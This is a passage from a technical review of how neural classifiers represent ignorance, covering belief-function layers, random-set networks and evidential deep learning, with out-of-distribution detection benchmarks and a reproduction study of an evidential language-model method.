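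The correlation may also measure the wrong kind of uncertainty. Disagreement about images like the blurred photo is mostly aleatoric, whereas the ignorance mass is supposed to represent a lack of evidence. Yager's rule mixes the two. If one head puts 0.9 on "cat", another puts 0.9 on "dog", and each leaves 0.1 uncommitted, the combined ignorance mass is 0.82. Of this, 0.81 comes from conflict between the heads and only 0.01 from the mass they both left uncommitted. Sulc points out that a developer can read these two parts separately, which seems wiser than reporting their sum as ignorance.

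Each head in this network multiplies the features by weights, without using distances, to get an amount of evidence for each class. Its ignorance mass is K/(E + K), where K is the number of classes and E is the total evidence. With three classes, 27 units of evidence for "cat" and none for the others give an ignorance mass of 3/30, or 0.1. If an unusual input makes the features 100 times as large, the evidence grows to about 2,700 and the ignorance mass falls to about 0.001. If all three heads favour "cat", the combined ignorance mass is nearly zero. The combined mass is high only if the heads produce little evidence or their outputs conflict, and training does not require either outcome for a truck.

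Discounting could help if the network learned when its heads were unreliable. Sulc included a small module that estimates each head's reliability from how well it agrees with the others, then tested it by feeding one head badly corrupted features. The module gave that head the lowest reliability of the three, but it was still 0.99995. Sulc concludes that this part of the design doesn't work when the heads share features, and suggests trying it with independent sources.

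### Random-set neural networks

Denœux's prototype classifier, Tong and colleagues' version of it and Sulc's network put mass only on single classes and on Θ, so they can't assign mass to a set such as {cat, dog}. In *Random-Set Neural Networks*, Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2023) propose a network that can. It outputs a belief for each class and for each of a chosen collection of larger sets.

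A network with 100 classes can't use every set of classes, because there are about 10³⁰ of them. To find useful sets, Manchingal and colleagues compute features of the training images with a standard network, compress them to three dimensions, and fit an ellipsoid around 95% of each class. They then keep the sets of classes whose ellipsoids overlap most, measured as the volume the ellipsoids share divided by the total volume they cover. They used 20 such sets for CIFAR-10 and 3,000 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In their tests, a small collection of sets often worked better than using every subset.

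For the animal classifier, the cat and dog ellipsoids would probably overlap most. The network might then have four outputs: {cat}, {dog}, {horse} and {cat, dog}. The training target for each output is 1 if the set contains the correct class and 0 otherwise, so a photo of a cat has targets of 1 for {cat} and {cat, dog} and 0 for the other two. The loss has three parts:

- a cross-entropy term, which penalises each output for differing from its target;
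- a penalty for negative masses;
- a penalty for masses that add up to more than 1.

The penalties are needed because the outputs are separate numbers between 0 and 1 that don't automatically form a belief function. Suppose the blurred photo gets beliefs of 0.45 in {cat}, 0.40 in {dog}, 0.01 in {horse} and 0.97 in {cat, dog}. The mass on {cat, dog} is the part of its belief that {cat} and {dog} don't account for, which is 0.97 − 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.12. The four masses add up to 0.98. After training, Manchingal and colleagues replace any negative masses with zero and give the remainder, here 0.02, to the set of all classes.

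Unlike softmax, this design allows every output to be low. If the network gives a photo of a truck beliefs of 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.10 for the same four sets, the masses add up to 0.12 and the other 0.88 goes to Θ. But no training target assigns any mass to Θ, because every training photo has a target of complete certainty, with all the mass on one class.

The loss also doesn't reward mass on {cat, dog}. Suppose there are very many photos like the blurred one, half of cats and half of dogs. The cross-entropy is lowest when the network outputs 1/2 for {cat}, 1/2 for {dog} and 1 for {cat, dog}, which leaves a mass of 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 on {cat, dog}. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, training would therefore produce ordinary probabilities. Mass on larger sets appears when the outputs fall short of this ideal. They may well fall further short on unfamiliar inputs, which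 would make the mass a useful warning, but the design doesn't guarantee this, so it needs to be tested.

Researchers have also applied the design to graph networks and language models. *Random-Set Graph Neural Networks* (Woodley, Tolloso and colleagues, 2026) uses it to classify the points of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network. Each point gets its own belief function, and the targets are again completely certain. In Manchingal's doctoral thesis, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a language model predicts a belief function over the next token (a word or part of a word), converts it to probabilities and then picks the token.

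*Epistemic Generative Adversarial Networks* (Mubashar and Cuzzolin, 2026) uses belief functions in a pair of networks, one that generates images and one that classifies images as real or fake. The belief values the second network assigns to "real" and "fake" can add up to less than 1, and the remainder represents ignorance about ambiguous images. The paper's main aim is to generate more varied images rather than to detect unfamiliar ones.

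### Does anything force ignorance far away?

Nothing in a random-set network ensures that its belief function becomes vacuous far from the training data. The argument that Hein and colleagues used for softmax applies with a small change. If we multiply an input to a ReLU network by larger and larger factors, the score behind each output eventually rises or falls at a constant rate, so each belief usually approaches 0 or 1. If all of them approach 0, the remainder goes to Θ and the belief function becomes vacuous. If {cat} and {cat, dog} approach 1 and the others approach 0, the network becomes certain of a cat. The outcome depends on these rates, which training constrains only through their effect on the outputs for the training photos. The penalties for invalid masses don't help, because training applies them to the same photos.

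Manchingal and colleagues' measurements show that ignorance often rises on unfamiliar images but can stay far from total. They report the gap between the lower and upper probability of the predicted class, which would be 1 for a vacuous belief function. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the average gap was 0.007 on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.26 on pictures of house numbers and 0.59 on another collection of photographs. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the average gap was 0.001 on digits and only 0.07 on pictures of clothing. For an ImageNet network, it was 0.24 on familiar images and 0.27 on images chosen as OOD.

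A developer could guarantee that any of these networks is vacuous for sufficiently distant features by discounting its output, with a discount rate that approaches 1 as the features move away from those of the training photos. Denœux's prototypes do essentially this. Discounting would still fail for a truck whose features match those of a cat.

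## Does evidential deep learning measure ignorance?

Evidential deep learning (EDL) aims to get an ignorance mass from one ordinary network in a single forward pass, without prototypes or repeated sampling of weights. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, trained a network to output an amount of evidence for each class. A low total is supposed to indicate ignorance.

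### From evidence to vacuity

EDL replaces softmax with a function that can't output negative numbers, such as a ReLU. Its output for class k is the evidence eₖ, and adding 1 gives that class's parameter in a Dirichlet distribution. If there are K classes and the parameters add up to S, then

belief in class k = eₖ/S, and vacuity = K/S.

These K + 1 numbers add up to 1. Suppose the network outputs 6 units of evidence for "cat", 1 for "dog" and none for "horse". The distribution is Dir(7,2,1) and S is 10, so the beliefs are 0.6, 0.1 and 0, and the vacuity is 0.3. With no evidence, the distribution is Dir(1,1,1) and the vacuity is 1.

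The conversion comes from *subjective logic*, Audun Jøsang's formalism for treating a Dirichlet distribution as an opinion. Vacuity corresponds to the ignorance mass m(Θ), and the rest of the mass goes to single classes. Both readings also give the same betting probabilities, since sharing the 0.3 equally among the animals gives pignistic probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which are the average probabilities under Dir(7,2,1).

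### What the training rewards

Sensoy and colleagues average the squared error over the Dirichlet distribution. For one labelled photo, this comes to

Σ [(yₖ − pₖ)² + pₖ(1 − pₖ)/(S + 1)], summed over all classes,

where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and pₖ is the average probability of class k. The second term is the variance, which shrinks as evidence accumulates. A separate penalty discourages evidence for wrong classes. It resets the correct class's parameter to 1 and measures how far the resulting distribution is from the uniform one. The weight of this penalty rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data, so that the network doesn't settle for total ignorance too early.

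This loss has no term for how many similar photos the network has seen. For a sharp photo of a cat, with no evidence for the other animals, raising the evidence for "cat" from 27 to 270 lowers the loss from 0.011 to 0.0001. More evidence for the correct class always lowers the loss, because the penalty doesn't apply to that evidence.

Suppose half the training photos like the blurred one are labelled "cat" and half "dog". Any evidence for "cat" then supports the wrong class half the time. If the network can output any amount of evidence, and the penalty has its full weight, the average loss is lowest with about 0.25 units of evidence for each animal. The vacuity is then 3/3.5, or 0.86, whether the training set contains a hundred such photos or a million. Sensoy and colleagues intended something like this, since they want the evidence to shrink to zero when the network can't classify a photo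 correctly. But the uncertainty about the blurred photo is aleatoric, whereas a vacuity of 0.86 indicates almost total ignorance.

### Between the two traditions

EDL borrows terms from belief functions, but it represents total ignorance with the uniform Dirichlet prior. If the classes are "cat", "dog" and "horse", merging the last two into "not cat" turns that prior into Dir(1,2), which EDL's two-class formulas treat as one unit of evidence for "not cat". The vacuity falls from 1 to 2/3 although no evidence has been added, whereas a vacuous belief function stays vacuous. EDL also adds up evidence like a count of observations instead of combining it with Dempster's rule.

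*Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi, 2026) argues that the method is approximate Bayesian inference. The paper proves this for a common form of the loss, which uses cross-entropy and penalises all evidence, including evidence for the correct class. In the underlying model, each photo has its own class probabilities, drawn from a Dirichlet prior, and one observed label drawn from those probabilities. The label counts as ν observations, so a photo labelled "cat" has the posterior Dir(1 + ν, 1, 1). The network learns to predict these posteriors from the photos, and can then predict one for a new photo.

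This is an odd model for a Bayesian to choose because it doesn't connect one photo's probabilities with another's. Without the network, it would assign every new photo a probability of 1/3 for each animal, whatever the training labels were. Counting one label as 90 observations also isn't ordinary Bayesian updating, so Carlotti and colleagues call the likelihood a "pseudo-likelihood". Still, the equivalence lets us calculate what the network is trained to output.

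### A constant in place of a count

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked this out for a wide class of EDL methods. Take the blurred photos again. Half the labels pull the network's output towards Dir(1 + ν, 1, 1) and the other half towards Dir(1, 1 + ν, 1). The loss measures the distance to these targets with a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages differences between the logarithms of two densities. The logarithm of a Dirichlet density is a weighted sum with the parameters as weights, so the best compromise simply averages the parameters. That gives Dir(1 + ν/2, 1 + ν/2, 1). In general, the ideal parameter for class k is

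prior parameter + ν × true probability of class k.

The true probabilities add up to 1, so the parameters always add up to the prior's total plus ν. With ten classes, a uniform prior and ν = 90, they add up to 100, and the vacuity is 10/100 = 0.1. Someone who updated a single uniform prior by counting photos of one kind would get a different answer at almost every sample size:

| Photos of one kind | Vacuity from counting them | Vacuity of the ideal EDL network |
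|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 90 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 990 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 99,990 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |

The developer fixes ν before training, since it is 1 divided by the weight of the penalty. An ordinary prior loses influence as data accumulate, but here the penalty applies once for every training photo, so doubling the number of photos doubles both the evidence and the pull towards the prior. Carlotti and colleagues show that a network that only memorises a finite training set ends up with the same vacuity on it.

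Shen and colleagues tested the prediction on real images by training EDL networks on training sets of different sizes. Accuracy on new images rose with the amount of data, but the measured epistemic uncertainty hardly changed.

The constant ν also distorts the class probabilities. If every photo of a certain kind shows a cat, the ideal ten-class network gives "cat" a probability of 91/100 when ν is 90, but only 10/19, or about 0.53, when ν is 9. Estimates of aleatoric uncertainty therefore depend on a setting unrelated to any randomness in the data.

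The exact formula doesn't cover the original loss of Sensoy and colleagues, which uses squared error and applies the penalty only to the incorrect classes. With that loss, vacuity on familiar photos depends on how ambiguous their labels are, as the sharp and blurred cats illustrate. With either loss, vacuity doesn't measure how much the network has learned.

### What about a truck?

The ideal output is defined only for inputs that occur in training. As with softmax, the loss doesn't constrain the output for a truck, whose vacuity could be 0.05 or 0.95. The hope is that evidence comes from recognisable patterns, such as a large circle for the digit 0, an example given by Sensoy and colleagues. An image without any familiar pattern would then produce little evidence, but a truck that shares some patterns with a horse could produce plenty.

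Their experiments were encouraging. They trained one network on handwritten digits and tested it on letters, and trained another on five classes of CIFAR-10 and tested it on the other five. On the unfamiliar images, EDL's average probabilities were closer to an even split than those of a deep ensemble and several Bayesian approximations. When they gradually rotated a handwritten 1, a softmax network classified it as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees, often with high confidence, whereas EDL's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees.

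A network that is unsure about everything would also do well on the tests with unfamiliar images. Carlotti and colleagues later found something close to this in networks trained on CIFAR-10. EDL's predictions for unfamiliar images were closer to an even split than those of any other method they tried, but its AUROC was only about 0.75.

*Prior Networks*, which Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales introduced in 2018, learn how to respond to OOD inputs from OOD examples in the training set. The training target is a sharp Dirichlet distribution for a familiar photo and a uniform one for an OOD example. Such a network can learn to assign high vacuity to trucks, provided the developer anticipated them and included them among the OOD examples.

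The original version also had trouble with ambiguous photos, because it used the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which favors a distribution that covers all the targets. With ν = 100, the targets for the blurred photo are Dir(101,1,1) and Dir(1,101,1), near two different corners of the space of probabilities. The single Dirichlet distribution that best covers both has parameters that sum to only about 0.7, less than the sum of 3 that represents total ignorance. Malinin and Gales reversed the divergence in 2019, which restores the averaged parameters.

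*Posterior Networks*, published by Bertrand Charpentier and colleagues in 2020, use a density model instead of OOD examples. The evidence for "cat" is the number of cats in the training set multiplied by the density of cat photos near the input's features. Where training photos are rare, the evidence should fade, much as it does in a prototype network. But the density model works on learned features, so a truck with cat-like features still gets evidence for "cat". Shen and colleagues also prove that the Posterior Network loss pulls towards the same fixed total as the other losses. In their tests on real images, neither OOD examples nor density models clearly helped. They found that Prior Networks were sensitive to architecture and that density models were unreliable even with a moderate number of features.

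### Can a loss teach a network to admit ignorance?

We can train a network to output accurate class probabilities because the labels match them on average. If 70% of a certain kind of photo show cats, predicting 0.7 gives the lowest average loss under a suitable loss function. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) asked whether any similar loss could train a network to output how uncertain it should be about the 0.7. This is difficult because the data contain no correct value for that uncertainty. The true probability is a fixed number, and how uncertain someone should be about it depends on what they have seen and assumed.

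Without a penalty, minimising the usual losses makes a network falsely certain. Suppose a network must give a distribution over a coin's probability of heads after one toss, which came up heads. Any spread in the distribution means averaging over some worse guesses, so the loss is lowest when all the probability is on "always heads". After a thousand tosses, the distribution is just as narrow but centred on a more sensible value.

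A penalty for straying from the uniform distribution prevents this, but makes the spread depend on the penalty's weight. Bengs and colleagues note an advantage of second-order distributions. If a box has one true set of odds, those odds may be 1/3 for each animal, but a uniform distribution over *probabilities* can't be a fact about the box, so it should always signal ignorance. They also point out that a network trained to minimise a loss may output a nearly flat distribution anyway, because doing so barely raises the loss. Under Shen and colleagues' formula with ν = 1, the ideal output for the fair draw is Dir(4/3, 4/3, 4/3), even after a million draws. Its vacuity is 0.75, although the odds are by then known almost exactly.

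Shen and colleagues found that two of the three main proofs in the 2022 argument wrongly treat the entropy of a distribution concentrated on a single point as 0 instead of minus infinity. One of the two theorems fails as a result. The other says that some uncertainty remains even with unlimited data if the penalty is too heavy, and a stronger form of it follows from Shen and colleagues' own formula.

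The simulation in the 2022 paper doesn't support its argument either. For a fair coin and a penalty weight of 1, the entropy of the learned distribution falls from 9.6 bits after 10 tosses to 3.2 bits after 100,000. Those figures fit a penalty applied once to the whole series, as in ordinary Bayesian updating. But the criticized losses apply the penalty to every toss, which would have stopped the entropy from falling like this.

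In a 2023 follow-up, the same three researchers argued that no loss that scores second-order predictions against individual labels gives the right incentive, even if we pretend that a true second-order distribution exists. For example, Dir(1,1,1) and Dir(100,100,100) both give the next label a 1/3 chance of being "cat", so we can't tell from one label per photo which is the better description. Shen and colleagues accept the mathematics but think it applies narrowly, because a network can still learn a second-order distribution if we give it one to copy.

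### Comparing vacuity with retrained networks

A suitable distribution for EDL to copy would also let us test its output. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proposes one, called the *reference distribution*. It is the distribution of predictions for a single photo that we would get by collecting many new training sets of the same size and training an ordinary network on each. It narrows as the training sets grow, because the networks then depend less on which photos happened to be collected.

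We can't draw new training sets from the real world whenever we want, so Jürgens and colleagues simulated the data. Each input was a number between 0 and 0.5, and the probability of the positive class varied smoothly between 0.5 and 0.9. They trained 100 ordinary networks to estimate the reference distribution, then compared it with the distributions that EDL networks predicted after training on 100, 500 or 1,000 points.

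Without a penalty, EDL gave almost no uncertainty anywhere if its loss averaged the errors of individual guesses, as the coin example would suggest. If the loss scored only the average guess, retraining the network on the same data could completely change the uncertainty. The penalty stabilised both versions, but the resulting uncertainty still differed substantially from the reference, most of all between 0.5 and 1, where there were no training data. Varying the penalty weight from 0 to 0.5 didn't clearly bring the uncertainty closer to the reference.

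Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty as an "uncertainty budget". Its weight fixes the total certainty the network can express across the training set, and training distributes that total in whatever way lowers the loss. Their general theorem is weaker than the simulations, since it guarantees only that for some penalty weight and some input, EDL's distribution will differ from the reference. The reference is also an imperfect standard for OOD inputs, because retrained networks, like the members of an ensemble, can all make the same mistake.

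### When learning stops

High vacuity can also result from how the network is trained. Suppose a photo of a cat produces raw scores of −2, −3 and −1. The ReLU turns all three into zero evidence. Changing the weights slightly would leave all three scores negative, so the loss wouldn't change and its gradient is zero. The network therefore learns nothing from this labeled photo, even though the photo's vacuity is 1. Softmax doesn't have this problem, because a wrong answer always produces a gradient.

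Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, call this the *zero-evidence region*. They prove that the gradient also approaches zero with the two common smooth replacements for the ReLU, though an exponential function keeps it larger than the alternatives do. Accuracy can fall sharply when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, an EDL network with a ReLU reached about 36% accuracy, nearly 40 points below an ordinary softmax network. Pandey, Choi and Yu add a term to the loss that rewards evidence for the correct class, so that photos in this region still affect the weights.

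A photo stuck in the zero-evidence region may well be typical of the training data. The network is in a sense ignorant about it, but only because training failed, and collecting more photos of the same kind may not help.

### Is a good ranking enough?

A defender of EDL can accept most of this and reply that OOD detection only requires ranking inputs. For that purpose, it doesn't matter that a score of 0.1 doesn't measure an amount of ignorance, as long as trucks score higher than cats. Jürgens and colleagues think this probably explains why EDL often detects OOD inputs well despite its faults.

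Shen and colleagues describe EDL as an *energy-based* OOD detector. Such detectors are trained to make the sum of a network's exponentiated class scores large for familiar inputs and small for OOD ones. EDL does nearly the same with the sum of the Dirichlet parameters. In their tests on CIFAR-10 with four collections of OOD images, detection improved as they reduced the penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.0001. At 0.0001, ν is 10,000, so the ideal vacuity on familiar images is 10/10,010, or about 0.001. Detection was therefore best at the setting that trains the network to give every familiar image a vacuity close to zero, however few images it trained on.

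The defence is fair for a developer who only wants a detector and will choose the threshold by testing. It does not justify a rule such as "abstain if vacuity exceeds 0.5", because changing the penalty weight changes which photos the rule rejects. Even whether a truck gets higher vacuity than a cat depends on how the network happens to generalise, unless the training includes OOD examples or a model of where the training data lie.

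### Counting nearby training data

Carlotti and colleagues propose replacing the constant ν with an estimate of how much training data lies near the input. They train an ordinary classifier and a separate density model, and set the evidence for each class to

number of training examples × density at the input × the classifier's probability for the class.

Suppose the first two factors multiply to 297 for an ordinary photo of a cat and to 0.03 for the thermal image. With three classes, the vacuities are 3/300 = 0.01 and 3/3.03 = 0.99. If we double the training set without changing the kinds of photos in it, the cat photo's vacuity falls to 0.005, so this version of vacuity responds to data as epistemic uncertainty should.

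They tested the method, which they call DIP-EDL, on networks trained on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, CIFAR-100 images | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDL | 75% | 0.759 | 0.752 |
| Posterior Network | 82% | 0.769 | 0.776 |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 0.907 | 0.963 |
| DIP-EDL | 95% | 0.900 | 0.966 |

DIP-EDL roughly matched the ensemble with a single pass through one network. It did less well on spectra from a telescope survey, where the networks were trained only on galaxies and quasars and had to flag stars as out-of-distribution. Its AUROC there was 0.68, against 0.74 for the ensemble.

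Carlotti and colleagues also removed one component at a time. Removing the density model lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-100 images to 0.50, because the total evidence is then the same for every image, while removing the classifier left it at 0.900. Detection therefore depends entirely on the density model, and the Dirichlet distribution only converts that model's output into probabilities.

That conversion still has some value. When they left out the number of training examples, AUROC again stayed the same, but the predictions for familiar images became nearly useless. Their average squared error rose from 0.10 to 0.77 because the evidence was too weak to move the probabilities away from an even split.

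The repair also has the weaknesses of density. Multiplying a density by the number of examples gives a count only for a region of a chosen size, so rescaling the features would change every vacuity. On CIFAR-10, the density model used 640 features from the trained classifier, so overlapping features remain a problem.

### Copying several networks

Shen and colleagues attribute EDL's problems to its use of a single trained network, which doesn't represent uncertainty about its weights. To fix this, they train several ordinary networks on random subsets of the training data, then train one EDL network to reproduce the spread of their predictions, a kind of copying called *distillation*. Earlier versions copied ensembles of networks with different starting weights, or the varying predictions of one network with parts randomly switched off.

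Suppose three networks trained to tell cats from dogs give an ordinary photo "cat" probabilities of 0.86, 0.90 and 0.94. A two-class Dirichlet distribution with the same average and variance has parameters that add up to about 83, so the vacuity is 2/83, or 0.02. If the networks give another photo 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the parameters add up to about 3.2 and the vacuity is 0.63. These totals reflect how much the networks actually disagree, and disagreement about familiar photos should shrink as the training set grows. Shen and colleagues report this decline with their method. Their method and the older ensemble version also outperformed the other EDL methods at detecting OOD images and the network's own mistakes, especially for networks trained on CIFAR-100. Their method requires training several networks first, but only one has to run afterwards.

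Distillation gives vacuity a meaning on inputs like the training data. It helps less with a photo of a truck, because the EDL network learns to copy the other networks only on the training photos of cats, dogs and horses. Even if the other networks' predictions for trucks differ widely, the EDL network has to extrapolate from how their predictions differ on those photos. A developer could add more varied images, which can be unlabelled, to the copying stage. But if all the other networks confidently classify a truck as a horse, a perfect copy will do the same and have low vacuity.

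## Which approach recognises unfamiliar inputs better, and what has gone wrong in use?

In most published comparisons, deep ensembles are the best or nearly the best at detecting unfamiliar images. The order of Bayesian networks and belief functions after them depends on who ran the test, and often on details that have little to do with how a model represents ignorance.

### Ten methods on CIFAR-10

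Sulc compared ten methods on networks trained on CIFAR-10, with five runs from different random starts for each. The seven OOD collections were CIFAR-100, house numbers, textures, handwritten digits, clothing and two kinds of random noise. These are the average AUROCs for six of the methods, with the standard deviation across runs where Sulc gives it:

| Method | Average AUROC | Standard deviation |
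|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of five networks | 0.954 | 0.002 |
| Belief layer with Dempster's rule | 0.912 | 0.012 |
| EDL | 0.895 | 0.031 |
| SNGP | 0.886 | |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.885 | |
| Belief layer with Yager's rule | 0.860 | 0.055 |

Monte Carlo dropout approximates a Bayesian neural network using little computation. It switches off random parts of one network, repeats this several times for the same input, and averages the predictions.

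The ensemble's lead is too large and steady to be luck, but the order of the other methods is much less certain. With five runs each, the gap of 0.017 between Dempster's rule and EDL is about as large as chance alone would produce. The version with Yager's rule varied so much that its better runs probably beat EDL's average.

A detector with an AUROC above 0.9 can still make many mistakes. Sulc also set each detector's threshold so that it sorted 95% of one group of images correctly, then measured its error rate on the other group. The error rate was 16% for the ensemble, 29% for Dempster's version and 34% for EDL.

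These results come from one small dataset, in a preprint whose sole author designed the two belief layers. Six of the seven collections are far-OOD, so the averages are a poor measure of performance on near-OOD inputs, such as a donkey shown to the animal classifier.

Sulc also has a reservation about the 0.912 score, because this version trains with the artificial floor under 1 minus the conflict mass. The objection is fair in principle, but the floor matters only when the sources contradict each other almost completely. That was rare on familiar test images, so the floor probably had little effect on the score.

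The scoring formula made a larger difference than the choice between the two traditions. Sulc applied two standard detectors to the raw class scores of the network with Yager's rule. The highest softmax probability gave an AUROC of 0.653, and the energy score, which adds up the exponentiated class scores, gave 0.863. That network had not learned to produce softmax probabilities, so 0.653 is not a fair estimate for an ordinary classifier.

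### Five networks against one

A deep ensemble has an obvious advantage over most of its rivals, because it contains several networks. *Sequential Bayesian Neural Subnetwork Ensembles* (2022) makes it possible to separate this advantage from the effect of being Bayesian. *Sequential Bayesian Neural Subnetwork Ensembles* (2022) reports these AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100:

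| | One network | Three networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.848 | 0.878 |
| Bayesian | 0.841 | 0.863 |

Going from one network to three raised the AUROC by 0.030 for ordinary networks and 0.022 for Bayesian ones. Making the networks Bayesian lowered it slightly in both columns. The table has no margins of error, so the small differences between the rows could be noise.

*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) found the opposite effect when comparing ensembles of ordinary networks with ensembles of Bayesian networks. Small Bayesian ensembles were better both at predicting familiar data and at detecting OOD inputs. With 10 or 20 members, they still detected OOD inputs better but gave lower probabilities to the right answers on familiar data. On QM9, a dataset of small molecules, however, an ensemble of ordinary networks with averaged weights beat one of the Bayesian versions.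 The paper concludes that the best method for OOD detection depends on the dataset and the model.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) tests five detectors trained on CIFAR-10 that all represent uncertainty by a credal set. One builds the set from a Bayesian neural network, and the other four build it from ensembles. The source of the networks mattered far more than the exact method of building the credal set. The Bayesian version had an AUROC of 0.867 on CIFAR-100 images and 0.892 on house numbers, while a basic ensemble version had 0.917 and 0.970. The AUROCs of the four ensemble versions were within 0.012 of one another on each of the six OOD collections.

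Results for ensembles also agree well between laboratories. Carlotti and colleagues' ensemble came within about 0.01 of the credal ensemble on both collections. Results for EDL do not agree. Carlotti and colleagues measured about 0.75 on both collections, whereas Sulc's average, over a set of tests that includes both, was 0.895. The difference may lie mostly in how well the underlying networks learned their task, since Carlotti and colleagues' EDL network classified 75% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly and Sulc's classified 94%.

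This makes it hard to attribute an AUROC to a representation. Two detectors with different names usually also differ in their features, loss, number of networks and scoring formula. To test the representation alone, an experimenter would have to keep the trained network fixed and change only the representation of ignorance.

### Random-set networks against Bayesian networks

The strongest claim for belief functions comes from Manchingal and colleagues, who designed random-set networks and also ran the comparison. They trained every method on the same kind of network, a ResNet50, and compared random-set networks with two Bayesian approximations, a deep ensemble of five and an ordinary network, among others. The Laplace bridge network converts a Gaussian approximation of the network's uncertainty into a Dirichlet distribution. The function-space network puts its prior on functions instead of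 weights. These are the AUROCs:

| Training data and OOD data | Random-set | Deep ensemble | Laplace bridge | Function-space | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.949 | 0.938 | 0.881 | 0.806 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-10, Intel scene photographs | 0.974 | 0.943 | 0.822 | 0.743 | 0.878 |
| Digits, clothing | 0.939 | 0.923 | 0.897 | 0.928 | 0.838 |
| Digits, Japanese characters | 0.968 | 0.958 | 0.956 | 0.917 | 0.945 |
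| ImageNet, ImageNet-O | 0.604 | 0.554 | 0.411 | 0.506 | 0.543 |

The random-set network came first in all five tests. Its lead over the deep ensemble was small, between about 0.01 and 0.05, but it needed only one network. The last row shows results for ImageNet-O, which contains photographs of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Even the best detector was only a little better than guessing on it. The Laplace bridge network was worse than guessing, since it tended to be more uncertain about familiar photographs than about unfamiliar ones.

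The large leads over the Bayesian networks are less impressive than they look, because the Bayesian networks seem to have trained poorly. The ordinary network also beat both of them in both CIFAR-10 tests. The function-space network classified only 80% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 92% for the ordinary network and 94% for the random-set network.

Manchingal and colleagues used one training schedule for all the methods because they considered separate tuning unfair. They mention that the function-space method's published results came from a smaller network, and that starting from pre-trained weights might have helped it. A shared schedule avoids one kind of bias but introduces another, because it can suit one method and leave another undertrained.

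Another problem is that the AUROCs for the random-set network come from the entropy of its pignistic probabilities, which mixes ignorance with known ambiguity. Suppose a network puts 0.5 on {cat} and 0.5 on {dog} for the blurred photo, and 0.7 on {horse} and 0.3 on Θ for the truck. The ignorance mass is 0 for the photo and 0.3 for the truck. But the pignistic probabilities are 1/2 and 1/2 for the photo, with an entropy of 1 bit, and 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for the truck, with an entropy of 0.92 bits. A detector that uses this entropy would rank the blurred photo as more foreign than the truck.

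So the random-set network's good results may come from training on sets of classes, which could produce better probabilities, rather than from any explicit measure of ignorance. Manchingal and colleagues recommend the gap between the upper and lower probability of the predicted class as a more direct measure of epistemic uncertainty, and say it works especially well on ImageNet-O. Their results hardly support this claim, because the gap averaged 0.24 for familiar images and 0.27 for ImageNet-O, with a standard deviation of about 0.27 in both groups. If both groups followed bell curves, that difference would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.54.

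No independent group appears to have published a replication of these comparisons. Woodley and colleagues, in their work on graphs, score the pignistic entropy and the probability gap separately, which is a better test of whether the belief function adds anything. They also compute the same entropy score for an ordinary network.

### Good rankings and wrong amounts

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so even a perfect AUROC would not show that a model assigns the right amount of ignorance. In Sulc's study, Dempster's rule ranked unfamiliar images better than Yager's rule did, but it gave almost no ignorance mass to the familiar images that people found most ambiguous.

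Conversely, a mistake in calculating the amounts can produce a good ranking from almost nothing, as it did in several tests of language models.

### One answer option too many

A large language model writes text by scoring every possible next token. For a multiple-choice question with options A to D, a developer can keep only the scores of those four letters, convert them into evidence and train the model with EDL's loss. The vacuity is then the number of options divided by the sum of the Dirichlet parameters. McNamara (2026), in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, tried to reproduce a 2025 paper that had trained Llama3-8B this way. The familiar questions came from OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions, and the OOD questions came from other collections.

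The 2025 paper also introduced a variant called information-bottleneck EDL (IB-EDL), which discourages the model from producing unnecessary evidence. It reported AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.95 for the variant's vacuity. McNamara got similar numbers from the published code but nothing close to them from an independent implementation. The difference came from a setting in the published code that scored familiar questions with four answer options and the OOD questions with five.

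Five options was correct for one OOD collection, CommonsenseQA, although that still made its scores incomparable with those of four-option questions. It was wrong for the two collections from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, ARC-E (easy) and ARC-C (challenging), where McNamara counted the options and found that 7,750 of the 7,787 questions have exactly four.

As a simplified example, suppose the model's Dirichlet parameters add up to 20 for an ARC question with four options, so the vacuity is 4/20, or 0.20. If the program mistakenly uses five in the numerator, the vacuity becomes 0.25. A familiar question with a sum of 17 has a vacuity of 4/17, or 0.24, so the ARC question now looks less familiar even though the model has more evidence about it. The published code also treated the model's score for the letter "E" as evidence for a fifth answer, which changed the sum.

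McNamara reran the published code with the correct number of options. For CommonsenseQA, this meant leaving out the questions whose correct answer was the fifth option. Vacuity then had these AUROCs:

| OOD questions | EDL, five options | EDL, four options | IB-EDL, five options | IB-EDL, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E | 0.855 | 0.546 | 0.961 | 0.596 |
| ARC-C | 0.866 | 0.601 | 0.967 | 0.670 |
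| CommonsenseQA | 0.873 | 0.650 | 0.941 | 0.597 |
| Mathematics | 0.951 | 0.918 | 0.979 | 0.865 |

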